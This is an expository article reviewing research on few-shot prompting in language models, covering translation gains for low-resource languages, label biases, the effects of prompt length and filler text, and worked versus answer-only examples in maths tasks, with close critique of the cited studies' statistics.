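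| Into | 0 examples | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamazight (Morocco) | 2.6 | 27.2 | 29.0 | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| Oro (Nigeria) | 13.6 | 17.7 | 24.8 | 35.0 | 42.9 |
| Ladin (Italy) | 38.9 | 39.4 | 45.5 | 49.3 | 53.9 |
| Mauritian Creole | 55.4 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 60.8 |

Across all ten languages, the gain from 1,000 examples ranged from 3.7 points for Sudanese Arabic to 35.6 points for Tamazight. The Tamazight gain came mostly from a change of script. Without examples, Gemini wrote Tamazight in Latin letters, while the reference translations use the Tifinagh script. One example was enough to make it switch, and that example accounted for 24.6 of the 35.6 points.

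Oro gives better evidence that examples convey label information. It uses the Latin alphabet with extra marks, and the first example added only 4.1 points, while the next 999 added 25.2. A model can learn the form of the answer from a few examples, so form can't easily explain gains that continue after hundreds. The examples probably supply words, spellings and grammar that the model lacks.

A native speaker of Oro rated Gemini's translations of one sentence on a scale of 0 to 100. The translations made with up to 10 examples looked fluent but were rated 0, and the one made with 250 examples was rated 60. The translation made with one example was in Igbo, a much more widely spoken Nigerian language. One sentence is weak evidence, but it suggests that the first few points of chrF++ can come from text that merely resembles the target language.

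The gains were much smaller for translation from these languages into English. Gemini already writes English well, so examples could only help it read the source. This fits the idea that examples help most with what the model can't yet do.

Examples can help about as much as fine-tuning. Google's open model Gemma 3 27B scored 28.4 on translation into Efik, another Nigerian language, when given 25 examples chosen for their similarity to the sentence being translated. After fine-tuning on 1,012 translated sentences, it scored 27.3 without examples.

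In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment*, Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026) had two AI tools classify school mathematics problems by how demanding they are, using a published guide for teachers. Adding two examples per category raised the number of right answers out of 12 from 7 to 8 for Google's Gemini and from 6 to 9 for Coteach, a tool for teachers. Coteach gained three answers and lost none, but under McNemar's test a split that uneven would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so the study is too small to be strong evidence.

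### Label biases

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the particular labels or surface features of the examples. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) describes two biases of this kind in GPT-3, and a third that comes from training:

- Majority label bias is a preference for answers that are frequent among the examples.
- Recency bias is a preference for answers near the end of the prompt.
- Common token bias is a preference for answers that are frequent in the training text, such as "United States" over "Saint Lucia".

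A preference for the majority label can be sensible, for instance when five of seven examples are about sport because most of the test articles are too. It becomes a bias when someone picks the examples for other reasons, and their proportions don't indicate how common each label is in the test.

Favoring the most recent examples is harder to justify, since the last example is no better evidence than the first. Kossen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they changed the rule linking inputs to labels partway through the examples. The models relied more on the examples closer to the question.

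They also found that preferences from training are hard to overcome. When the labels in the examples contradicted what the model would have predicted without them, adding examples improved performance only up to a point. Extra instructions helped but did not solve the problem. So a model can be too easily swayed by a stray label and still fail to fully adopt a consistent new rule.

*Calibrate Before Use* proposes measuring the bias and correcting for it. The method replaces the question with an input such as "N/A" and records the probability of each answer. Because this input has no content, any preference among the answers must come from the prompt or from training, and rescaling the probabilities removes it. The method needs access to the probabilities, which some hosted models don't provide.

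### Llama 4 Maverick on Ukrainian news

Balanced examples remove the majority label as a source of error, but accuracy can still fall. Ovcharov gave Meta's Llama 4 Maverick seven examples from the Ukrainian SIB-200, one for each topic, and its accuracy fell by 7.8 percentage points. Ukrainian was one of four languages in which examples made this model less accurate. Without examples, its errors were spread over the topics roughly in proportion to their size. With examples, its predictions shifted towards science/technology and politics, and the share of geography sentences it labelled correctly (its recall) fell from 76.5% to 41.2%.

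The test has only 17 geography sentences, so this is a fall from 13 correct to 7. Even if all six changes were from right to wrong, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and any change from wrong to right would weaken the result. On the Russian version, geography recall fell from 70.6% to 23.5%, or from 12 sentences to 4. These are translations of the same 17 sentences, so the second result supports the first but isn't independent of it.

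Ovcharov also reports that recall on entertainment fell from 82.1% to 64.3%. These figures can't be right for a class of 19 sentences, because no whole number out of 19 gives either percentage. Both would fit a class of 28.

Ovcharov attributes the losses to anchoring, arguing that the model gave too much weight to surface patterns in the examples. This is plausible, but the error analysis does not test it. Recall fell on geography even though the prompt included a geography example, so the model was not simply repeating the labels it saw. Perhaps that single example was unusual and narrowed the category, as the exception did in the chipmaker calculation. The simplest check would be to swap in other examples and see whether the errors change accordingly. In another test, on Ukrainian court decisions, balancing the labels did not remove the losses.

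### Sixteen examples of one kind of question

Examples can also be unrepresentative when their labels are perfectly balanced. Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?*, tested Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with one billion weights, on 5,760 questions such as "If someone walks south along the east shore of a lake, in which direction is the lake?" (The answer is west.) There are eight possible answers, so random guessing would get about 12.5% right.

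Without examples, the model scored 4.38%, worse than guessing. In 72% of its errors it repeated a direction from the question, which is nearly always wrong here. Sixteen examples from all six question templates raised the score to 11.43%. In another run, all 16 examples came from the lake template, with each of the eight answers appearing twice, and the test used the other five templates. Accuracy fell from 7.35% to 3.75%.

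Andreakis and colleagues attribute the fall to a shortcut. In the lake template, the answer is always the opposite of the named shore, and they say the other templates reverse this rule. But only two of the five other templates they list do. Those two ask where the sea is from the shore of an island, where someone on the east shore has the sea to the east. In the other three, the answer is still the opposite of the named side.

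A model that had learned the shortcut should therefore have scored about 60%. Fine-tuning the same model on the lake template alone gave 58.73%, with near-perfect scores on the three templates where the shortcut works and 0% on the two where it doesn't. The model with examples scored 3.75%, so it had not learned the shortcut.

Unrepresentative examples may not fully explain the drop in accuracy either. When the examples could come from any template and only the questions beginning "She is" were held out for the test, accuracy fell further, from 7.40% to 2.60%. Each of these figures seems to come from a single set of 16 examples, so some of the variation may be due to which examples were drawn.

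The safer conclusion is that this small model could not use the pairing. With 400 examples from the lake template, 50 for each answer, it answered "south" to 3,380 of 4,800 questions. Pan and colleagues likewise found little task learning in small models, however many examples they added. The model's size did not prevent it from learning the rule through training, since it scored 100% after fine-tuning on a mixture of all the templates.

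### When label information helps

Examples have less to add when the model can already apply the labeling rule. A rough test is the model's accuracy without examples, counting only readable replies. If accuracy is near its maximum, as on easy news topics, typical examples can add very little, and the main thing left to check is whether they hurt. If accuracy is low, examples may supply the rule, provided the model is large enough to learn from them.

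The information that examples give a model depends on how well they represent the test items. Lu and colleagues varied this for six of their languages, where they could use translated Bible verses as examples. The test sentences came from Wikipedia. The table compares 1,000 Bible examples with 1,000 examples from the same collection as the test sentences, again for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with scores in chrF++ points.

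| Into | No examples | Bible | Same collection as the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efik | 31.3 | 35.4 | 35.9 |
| Ibibio | 25.0 | 33.1 | 34.4 |
| Oro | 13.6 | 25.3 | 43.2 |
| Emakhuwa | 26.8 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| Quechua | 33.4 | 32.5 | 38.8 |

Choosing similar examples also reduces the number needed. Across the ten languages, the 50 examples that shared the most words with the English sentence gave an average score of 40.3, and it took 250 random examples to reach 40.2. The advantage disappears at 1,000 examples because the pool has only 1,012 sentences, so both methods use almost all of it.

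For Efik, the Bible was nearly as good a source of examples as Wikipedia. For Quechua, 1,000 correct translations from the Bible lowered the score by 0.9 points compared with no examples, while sentences from the right source raised it by 5.4 points.

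## What extra length does when the examples add no information

The 1,000 Bible verses that lowered Gemini's Quechua score also made the prompt tens of thousands of tokens longer. The score could have dropped because of the biblical language or because of the length, and comparing scores with and without the examples can't separate the two.

### Length without information

Extra tokens add length without information when they leave the right answer, its form and the labelling rule unchanged. More match reports labelled Sports come close to this if the model already sorts match reports correctly and answers in one word. The length of a few-shot prompt is roughly

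prompt length ≈ instruction + question + *k* × mean example length,

where *k* is the number of examples. Suppose the instruction takes 30 tokens, the question 40, and an example 45 because it also includes the answer. Without examples the prompt has 70 tokens. With seven it has 70 + 7 × 45 = 385, or 5.5 times as many. The total grows much faster when the texts are long. Rotman, Kopilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Examples into Task Instructions*, classified excerpts from sales calls, and their prompts reached about 25,000 tokens with 100 examples.

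Harm from length differs from anchoring, which comes from what the examples contain. If length is the cause, other text of the same length should hurt performance as much as the examples do. A length-matched control tests this by replacing the examples with such text. The control cannot isolate length completely, because random words, blank space and essays all have properties besides length.

### Random text in place of the examples

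Ovcharov included a control of this kind in the comparison of 12 downloadable models, but used it to study the models' internal states, not their accuracy. A common explanation for harmful examples, which Ovcharov calls the distortion hypothesis, is that they push these states away from the right answer. If so, a bigger push should do more harm.

The test used the Ukrainian SIB-200 sentences and went as follows:

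1. Run the prompt without examples and record the hidden state at the point where the model is about to answer. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that represents the text so far inside the model.
2. Do the same with the examples in place, which makes the prompt 5 to 8 times longer.
3. Do the same with random tokens of equal length instead of the examples.
4. Measure how far each of the two longer prompts moved the state from where it was without examples.

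The measure is cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. It is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. With **h** for the hidden state under each prompt:

- few-shot shift = 1 − cos(**h**_zero-shot, **h**_few-shot)
- random-text shift = 1 − cos(**h**_zero-shot, **h**_random)
- content part = few-shot shift − random-text shift

Across the ten of 12 models that gave usable answers, the few-shot shift did not predict the few-shot effect (r = 0.20, p = 0.59), but the part of the shift due to the examples' content did (rho = 0.65, p = 0.043). Models whose states changed more because of that content gained more from the examples, which is the opposite of what the distortion hypothesis predicts.

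Ovcharov's abstract attributes 40% to 79% of the shift to prompt length. The full results give a lower figure for most models:

| Model | Few-shot shift | Random-text shift | Content part | Random text's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.319 | 0.252 | 0.067 | 79% |
| DeepSeek R1 14B | 0.295 | 0.179 | 0.116 | 61% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.451 | 0.205 | 0.246 | 45% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.325 | 0.106 | 0.219 | 33% |
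| Falcon3 7B | 0.327 | 0.103 | 0.224 | 31% |
| Nemotron 8B | 0.277 | 0.064 | 0.213 | 23% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.219 | 0.047 | 0.172 | 21% |
| Falcon Mamba 7B | 0.035 | 0.007 | 0.027 | 20% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.201 | 0.033 | 0.168 | 16% |
| Granite 8B | 0.610 | 0.087 | 0.523 | 14% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.109 | 0.014 | 0.096 | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.157 | 0.017 | 0.139 | 11% |

Only three models are above 40%, and the median is about 22%. For most models, the content of the examples changed the state far more than random text did.

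The contrast between the two correlations is also weaker than it looks. The 0.20 appears to be an ordinary correlation, while the 0.65 is a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models. Recomputing both kinds from the published figures gives ordinary correlations of 0.37 for the few-shot shift and 0.42 for the content part, and rank correlations of 0.42 and 0.65. Ovcharov also writes that the rank correlation falls from 0.65 to 0.50 without Granite 8B. It should rise to 0.87, because Granite has by far the largest content part but only a middling gain.

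So the relationship may be real, but ten models aren't enough to establish its cause. Among the three Qwen3 models, both the content part and the gain on news shrink as the models get larger. Small models may have more to gain from examples and also have states that are easier to move.

The subtraction is also flawed because cosine distances don't add up like lengths along a line. In Llama 3.3 70B, the examples turned the hidden state by about 47 degrees and the random text by about 42. The two states could be almost identical or nearly at right angles. A small content part therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the examples, as Ovcharov suggests it did. Comparing the few-shot state directly with the random-text state would show whether it did.

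Ovcharov acknowledges that random text differs from real examples in more than length, since it has no grammar and an unusual mix of tokens. More importantly, the study has no accuracy scores for the random-text prompts, so this control can't show whether length makes answers worse.

### Hiding the examples from the model

Ovcharov ran a second test on Llama 3.3 70B, the only model that did worse with examples on the news sentences. The test set the attention from the last token to every example token to zero in all layers, so the model could not look at the examples from that position when it answered. The examples stayed in the prompt, which kept the question at the same place in a long prompt.

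| Prompt | Accuracy | Correct out of 204 |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 58.3% | 119 |
| Examples visible | 55.9% | 114 |
| Examples masked | 59.3% | 121 |

Ovcharov concludes that the content of the examples harmed this model and that the extra length helped it. The claim about length rests on a difference of two sentences, which is too small to support it. The claim about content rests on a difference of seven, and Ovcharov doesn't say how many answers changed in each direction. Under McNemar's test, a net gain of seven is significant at the 5% level only if no more than one answer went from right to wrong.

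The mask was also incomplete. It blocked only the last token from attending to the examples, so information from them could still reach it through the question's tokens. Ovcharov tested one model, with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, so the harm may come from the compression. Even so, if masking does recover the lost accuracy, the prompt's length did not lower it, because the masked prompt was just as long.

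### Blank space, neutral text and rival statements

Most direct tests of length use far longer prompts than these. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took problems that models can solve in a short prompt and inserted up to 30,000 irrelevant tokens between the facts and the question. They used essays first, then blank space, and finally text that they masked completely. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the masked text lowered accuracy by the following numbers of points:

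| Task | Accuracy with no filler | 3,750 tokens | 7,500 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.1% | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.3 | −19.6 |
| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 62.8% | −11.3 | −15.9 | −15.5 | −21.1 |
| Writing code | 57.3% | −5.5 | −22.0 | −16.5 | −50.0 |
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0% | −11.0 | −35.0 | −24.0 | −50.0 |

The models could still find the facts, since Llama reproduced 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word from prompts of 30,000 tokens. Du and colleagues conclude that length alone hurts performance.

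A few-shot prompt keeps the facts and the question together at the end. Du and colleagues also tried a layout closer to that, with all the blank space before the problem. At 30,000 tokens, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral 7B up to 17.

The hosted models in the study were mostly steadier. OpenAI's GPT-4o lost at most 2.1 points on the exam questions when blank space was added, and Google's Gemini 2.0 gained 6 to 9 points on school mathematics. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 42 points on the exam questions with 7,500 blank tokens, but its results may be unreliable. Its figures for coding and for adding numbers are identical at every length, which looks like a copying error.

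Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes the conclusion that length is to blame. The argument starts from how attention works. A model scores every earlier token for relevance and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The share that goes to the relevant fact is

*a** = e^*s** / (e^*s** + Σ e^*sⱼ*),

where *s** is the fact's score and the *sⱼ* are the scores of everything else. Suppose the fact scores 10 and each filler token scores 0. A thousand filler tokens reduce the fact's share only to 96%, because e^10 is about 22,000. One rival statement that also scores 10 cuts it to about half.

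To test this, Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in text of varying length and asked for the code. The filler was either neutral text, such as random numbers, or similar sentences about codes, some of which gave the river a different code. With neutral filler, the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 scored 96% to 100% at every length up to 32,000 tokens. With the similar sentences, it scored 11% to 21%.

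The damage came mainly from direct contradictions. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five small models Liu tested were right 97% to 100% of the time when no other sentence named the river, and 25% to 52% when at least one did. Sentences of the same form about other things did little harm. Few-shot examples fall between these two cases because they concern other inputs but fill the same answer slot as the question, usually with a different label.

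Liu also masked the neutral filler, as Du and colleagues had done. At 32,000 tokens, masking lowered the Qwen model's score by 46 points, although the same text didn't lower it when visible. Masking leaves a gap of thousands of positions between neighbouring visible tokens, which never occurs in training, so the drop from masked text doesn't cleanly measure the effect of length. This matters less for Ovcharov's test, where the hidden stretch was probably only a few hundred tokens.

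Neutral text can still lower scores on some tasks, though. Liu tested the same Qwen model on exam questions with and without 4,096 tokens of filler. It scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with blank space. Long runs of blank space are rare in ordinary writing, and this result suggests that some of the loss Du and colleagues measured came from how unusual such input is.

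The same distinction helps explain Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), which tested 18 models on finding a fact in texts of increasing length. All did worse as the text grew. But the texts were essays or research papers, and the hidden facts were about themes common in those texts, such as advice on writing. Adding one sentence that resembled the fact but didn't answer the question lowered scores further, and adding four lowered them more. The results show that long prompts are harder in practice, but the filler was not neutral.

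Very short prompts show the effect of content most clearly. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put one sentence or word before "The capital of Germany is" and recorded the change in the logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) of "Berlin".

| Text before the question | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
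| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |

The one-shot example about France helps, but the last sentence hurts despite being about as long. Although this comparison uses a single query, it holds length nearly constant.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, did the same with actual examples. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, so after A B C D A B the right answer is C. They gave five small Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, the question alone, the question with two examples totaling 16 tokens, or the question with those 16 tokens in scrambled order. The table shows averages over their six groups of common and rare words.

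| Model size | Question only | Two examples | Examples scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 16% | 27% | 27% |
| 160 million | 51% | 71% | 54% |
| 410 million | 75% | 92% | 49% |
| 1 billion | 83% | 89% | 45% |
| 1.4 billion | 79% | 97% | 59% |

In the smallest model, any extra text helped equally, but from 410 million weights upward, the real examples helped and the scrambled ones hurt, by 20 to 39 points on average. Sixteen tokens are too few for length to explain a loss of that size. Scrambled text isn't neutral either, because its tokens still repeat but different tokens follow them each time, which is evidence against copying. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that their control can't separate the benefit of orderly examples from the harm of disorder.

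Results are similar for larger models. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL 32B, which takes both pictures and text, with 16 examples and with substitutes of the same length. On counting tasks, examples reduced to their pictures gave only part of the improvement that complete examples gave.

### Stable averages, unstable answers

For recent models, irrelevant text often barely lowers average accuracy. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of made-up words, built from random letters, before questions from four tests. They ran each question 20 times with and without this text to estimate how often a model gets it right. The table shows their results for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. All columns except the first are in percentage points.

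| Model | Accuracy without the text | Average change | Mean size of change per question | Loss on the worst-hit tenth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

The last two columns exclude the variation that chance alone would produce. DeepSeek's average hardly changed, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. On a test of difficult science questions, the meaningless text raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's accuracy by 8.5 points.

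The affected questions differed across models, with almost no correlation. Ten tokens of invented words were enough to change some answers. The loss on the worst-hit questions stopped growing after 100 tokens for GPT-5.5 but kept growing up to 10,000 tokens for GPT-5.4.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang tried other kinds of irrelevant text on GPT-5.4. Individual answers changed most when the text was a conversation in which the model had already answered 20 other questions from the same test. This is close to a few-shot prompt, except that the answers are the model's own and can be wrong.

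This instability makes a small few-shot effect hard to interpret. If adding examples changes 20 answers out of 200, some of those changes might also occur with meaningless text of the same length. McNemar's test, which counts changed answers, shows whether the few-shot prompt differs from the zero-shot prompt, but not whether the examples' content caused the difference. Testing that requires also measuring accuracy with meaningless text of the same length in place of the examples, preferably using several different random texts.

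In smaller experiments, the effect of padding also depended on the task and the type of filler. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), models handled many separate inputs in one prompt, and adding neutral sentences that lengthened each input from about 136 to 326 tokens had little effect on success. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026), 2,000 to 5,000 tokens of padding did not affect some models, but others did much worse when the padding was in English and the questions were about Korean spelling. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) found that irrelevant text sharply lowered accuracy on HotpotQA, where the answer combines facts from several passages, but had little effect on SQuAD, where a single passage holds the answer.

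### Too many examples

Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, use the term over-prompting for giving a model so many examples that it performs worse. They gave seven models 0 to 160 examples and asked them to classify software requirements, for instance by whether each describes what a program does or how well it must do it. On the larger of their two collections of requirements, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B peaked at about 5 to 20 examples and then slowly declined. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral 7B kept improving, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start.

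Length is a weak explanation for most of these declines. The requirements in this collection average about 15 words, so 20 examples take up only a few hundred tokens and 160 take up perhaps 3,000 to 4,000. In the tests by Du and colleagues, adding 7,500 blank tokens barely lowered GPT-4o's scores on exam questions.

The content also changed as the prompts grew. Tang and colleagues added the examples most similar to the question first, judged by shared distinctive words, so each addition was less relevant than the last. Without a length-matched control, the study can't show whether the extra length or the weaker examples hurt performance. Tang and colleagues suggest that about 8 billion weights may be the threshold for using examples well, but Mistral 7B is below that size and kept improving, while the much larger GPT-4o declined.

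The errors of the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, suggest other causes. With more than 20 examples, it tended to put every requirement in the same class or to guess. In the 12-class version, it often assigned several classes to one requirement, which is an error in output format.

Okuma's blog post *I Tested 12 LLMs With Few-Shot Examples* reports a much steeper fall. On a delivery-route planning task, Gemini 3 Flash scored 93% with zero or one example, 43% with two and 30% with eight, while Gemma 3 27B stayed near 90%. The tests were small, another model graded the routes, and nothing controlled for length. Still, the 50-point drop from one example to two is hard to attribute to length, since the second example adds no more text than the first did. Most other model-task pairings in the post improved with examples.

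### Removing the length and keeping the information

If most of a prompt's length is redundant, a shorter prompt should work as well. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Demonstrations Do You Need for In-context Learning?*, compared the usual seven or eight examples with a single one drawn at random from the same set. They tested OpenAI's code-davinci-002 on arithmetic, common sense and simple logic. Using one example lowered accuracy by 0 to 7 points. For most questions, nearly any of the examples was enough. When the model was given the examples one at a time, at least six of them led to the right answer on about 58% of the common-sense questions.

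They also report that the model solves about 83% of school mathematics problems with one well-chosen example, against 60% with all eight. But they chose that example by trying each one separately on every question and keeping one that led to the right answer. The 83% is therefore the share of questions the model got right in at least one of eight attempts, and no one could reach it without knowing the answers. Eight attempts would raise the score even if the model's success varied only by chance from one attempt to the next.

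A related result has the same flaw. Accuracy on easy questions fell as more examples that had each worked alone were added, and accuracy on hard questions rose as more examples that had each failed alone were added. Choosing examples this way set the starting accuracy at 100% and 0%, so it could only fall on the easy questions and rise on the hard ones. Interference between examples may still be part of the explanation, but this test can't establish that.

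Rotman and colleagues went further and removed the examples from the final prompt. Their task was to decide whether an excerpt from a sales call mentions, for instance, the customer's problems or who makes the buying decision. A language model read the labelled examples and wrote a short description of the task or a list of criteria, which replaced the examples. They compared this with the raw examples and with two ways of shortening them. The F1 scores are averaged over five models and five tasks, and the zero-shot score was 71.5.

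| What the prompt contains | Tokens with 100 examples | F1 with 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| The examples themselves | about 25,000 | 60.7 |
| The examples with half their tokens pruned | about half | 62.1 |
| A summary of each example | about 12,500 | 64.7 |
| Criteria drawn from the examples | under 600 | 70.3 |
| A description drawn from the examples | under 200 | 72.6 |

The raw examples lowered the score by 10.8 points. Halving their length recovered only 1.4 of those points when a program deleted tokens, and 4.0 when a model wrote summaries. Both shortened prompts were still very long, so length may explain part of the remaining loss. But they were similar in length and scored differently. The pruned examples were sentence fragments, while the summaries were readable.

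The description scored 1.1 points above zero-shot. That is a small gain for 100 labelled examples, which suggests that the models already had most of the information about what the labels meant.

Condensing the examples into a description shortens the prompt, but it also removes the odd details of individual calls and any misleading case. The description's advantage over the raw examples may therefore come partly from preventing anchoring. It also depends on which model writes the description. Smaller models improved when larger models wrote criteria for them, but got worse with descriptions from the larger models. Four of five annotators who edited Claude Sonnet 3.7's descriptions by hand raised its score, by up to 2 points.

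## Examples in reasoning tasks: bare answers, worked solutions and reasoning models

When a model classifies sales calls, it only has to write the label that the parser needs. In a mathematics problem, the parser needs only a number, but the model is more likely to get the number right if it writes out the steps first. An example that shows only the number can correct the format of the answer but lower the score, because the model may follow the example and skip the steps.

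### One word problem, answered two ways

An answer-only example gives the final answer without the steps that lead to it, like the first pair here:

```
Question: A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many rolls are left?
Answer: 18

Question: A school buys 14 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 5 pencils to each of its 23 pupils. How many pencils are left?
Answer:
```

A model that follows this pattern replies with a number at once. A worked solution shows the steps as well, so the baker's answer would become:

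```
Answer: The baker has 6 × 8 = 48 rolls. After selling 30, there are 48 − 30 = 18 left. The answer is 18.
```

The model would then probably write that the school has 14 × 12 = 168 pencils and gives away 5 × 23 = 115, which leaves 168 − 115 = 53.

The right answer is 53 either way, but it is harder for the model to reach after the answer-only example. A model writes one token at a time and does a fixed amount of computation for each. After the answer-only example, it has to do two multiplications and a subtraction before it writes its first token. It can do one small calculation at a time after the worked solution, and each result stays in the text, where the model can use it in later steps.

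Suppose a model solves 90% of such problems when it writes out the steps and 50% when it doesn't, and that answer-only examples make it skip the steps in 30% of its replies. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%. In general,

few-shot effect = −(share of replies that lose their steps) × (accuracy with steps − accuracy without),

provided the examples change nothing else and the affected replies are typical ones. If a task needs no steps, the second factor is close to zero and the same examples do no harm.

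### Three bare answers in DEEPSEA

Han and colleagues, whose benchmark covers 12 Southeast Asian languages, compared prompts containing three examples with prompts containing none on four kinds of task. The examples made results notably worse on school mathematics and on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, but they helped most models on question answering and summarization. The examples for the reasoning tasks gave only direct answers. Han and colleagues suggest that this held the models to a direct-answer format, whereas without examples the models were freer to write out their reasoning.

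The explanation is plausible, but the comparison changed two things at once. The zero-shot prompts for mathematics and science told the models to reason step by step, while the examples gave bare answers. Han and colleagues print their zero-shot prompts but not the three-shot ones, so it is unclear whether the latter kept the instruction. If they did, the models followed the examples instead of the instruction. If they didn't, part of the loss may come from the missing instruction. Either way, the result covers only bare answers and doesn't show that worked solutions would also have hurt.

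Question answering offers a partial check. The zero-shot prompt for that task also included an instruction to give the thinking process, yet adding three examples helped most models. Copying a phrase from a passage takes little reasoning, so a model loses little by skipping the steps, and the examples show how long the phrase should be.

The models also had little room to improve on mathematics. Seven of the 11 models in the main comparison solved at least 96% of the English problems without examples, so examples could raise their scores by at most 4 percentage points but could lower them by far more.

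The missing condition is a prompt containing the same three problems with worked solutions. Other researchers have tested such prompts on mathematics for several years.

### Worked solutions and the last number

Worked solutions became common in 2022, when researchers at Google showed that examples with written-out steps led models to reason in steps too, a technique they called chain-of-thought prompting. In the same year, another group found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" could produce such reasoning without any examples. Whether worked solutions lead a model to reason in steps is therefore a separate question from what they add to a plain instruction.

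Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested instruction-tuned open models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, which ranges from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They used all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test, which are school word problems that typically take three or four steps, and all 5,000 in the MATH test, which come from high-school competitions. Every prompt, with or without examples, told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a LaTeX box.

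The first finding concerned scoring. Popular evaluation tools score GSM8K by taking the last number in the reply as the answer. The worked solutions in the usual set of examples end with a sentence that gives the answer, so a model that copies their format puts its answer last. A model without examples puts its answer in a box and may then write more. If it boxes 53 and adds that this is enough for 10 more pupils, the tool takes 10 as the answer.

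When Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the number in the box, the zero-shot scores rose substantially and passed all the few-shot scores. That comparison is uneven because they corrected only the zero-shot scores, but they used the corrected program for both kinds of prompt in later experiments.

They also blanked out the examples piece by piece under the old program. Replacing the example questions with "xxx" lowered accuracy, and replacing the solutions too lowered it further. Some of the benefit remained until they also removed the phrase "So the answer is", when accuracy dropped back to the zero-shot level. This is strong evidence that the examples had been helping the parser.

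With the corrected program, Cheng and colleagues gave the models eight examples from the training problems, chosen in seven ways that ranged from random selection to methods that favour complex or varied problems. Nearly all the scores were about the same as the zero-shot score or lower. The few gains were around 0.2 percentage points, or about three problems on GSM8K. On the harder MATH problems, almost every set of examples lowered the score.

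Error counts for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K show how precise "about the same" is:

| | Number of problems |
|---|---|
| Wrong with both prompts | 91 |
| Wrong only without examples | 92 |
| Wrong only with eight examples | 91 |

The model solved 1,136 problems without examples and 1,137 with them, a difference of less than 0.1 percentage points. A paired 95% interval extends about 2 percentage points to either side, so the examples could still have a small effect in either direction.

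The same counts cast doubt on Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that strong models tend to ignore the examples. They found that replacing half of the example tokens with "XXX" usually did little damage, and that Qwen2.5-7B gave the examples little attention while writing its answer. Yet the examples changed the outcome on 183 of the 1,319 problems for the Llama model. The model always picked the most probable token, so this was not random variation between attempts. The worked solutions therefore had some influence, though they may have acted only as a disturbance, since irrelevant text can also change many answers without moving the average.

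Cheng and colleagues had two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1, write the example solutions. These generally did somewhat better than the standard set of eight examples. In a few settings they also beat the zero-shot prompt, for instance when Qwen2.5-72B was given six of the Qwen2.5-Max solutions on MATH.

### Models that still gain from worked solutions

Weaker and older models did benefit from examples under the corrected program. Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and the first Qwen 7B all improved significantly, while Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without examples. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have learned step-by-step solutions in training, while weaker ones have to get the steps from the prompt. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since Llama 2 7B has more than four times as many weights as Qwen2.5-1.5B.

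*GRAD* (2025) reports a contrasting result. It trains a model to write examples for each question, and these significantly helped Qwen2.5-14B on questions similar to the training data. Smaller models did better without examples when the questions were less similar, as if the examples were noise. The two results may differ because a capable model can use examples fitted to the question, whereas Cheng and colleagues used existing training problems.

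Cheng and colleagues left out base models, which have had no instruction tuning, because their replies were unstable. These models still depend on examples. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on one such model, describes reasoning tests as particularly sensitive to the examples in the prompt. On 500 MATH problems, longer worked solutions generally raised the scores of the base models it compares, although individual models responded differently. The developers then selected examples that worked well across several models, so the scores they report on standard tests reflect a favourable choice of examples.

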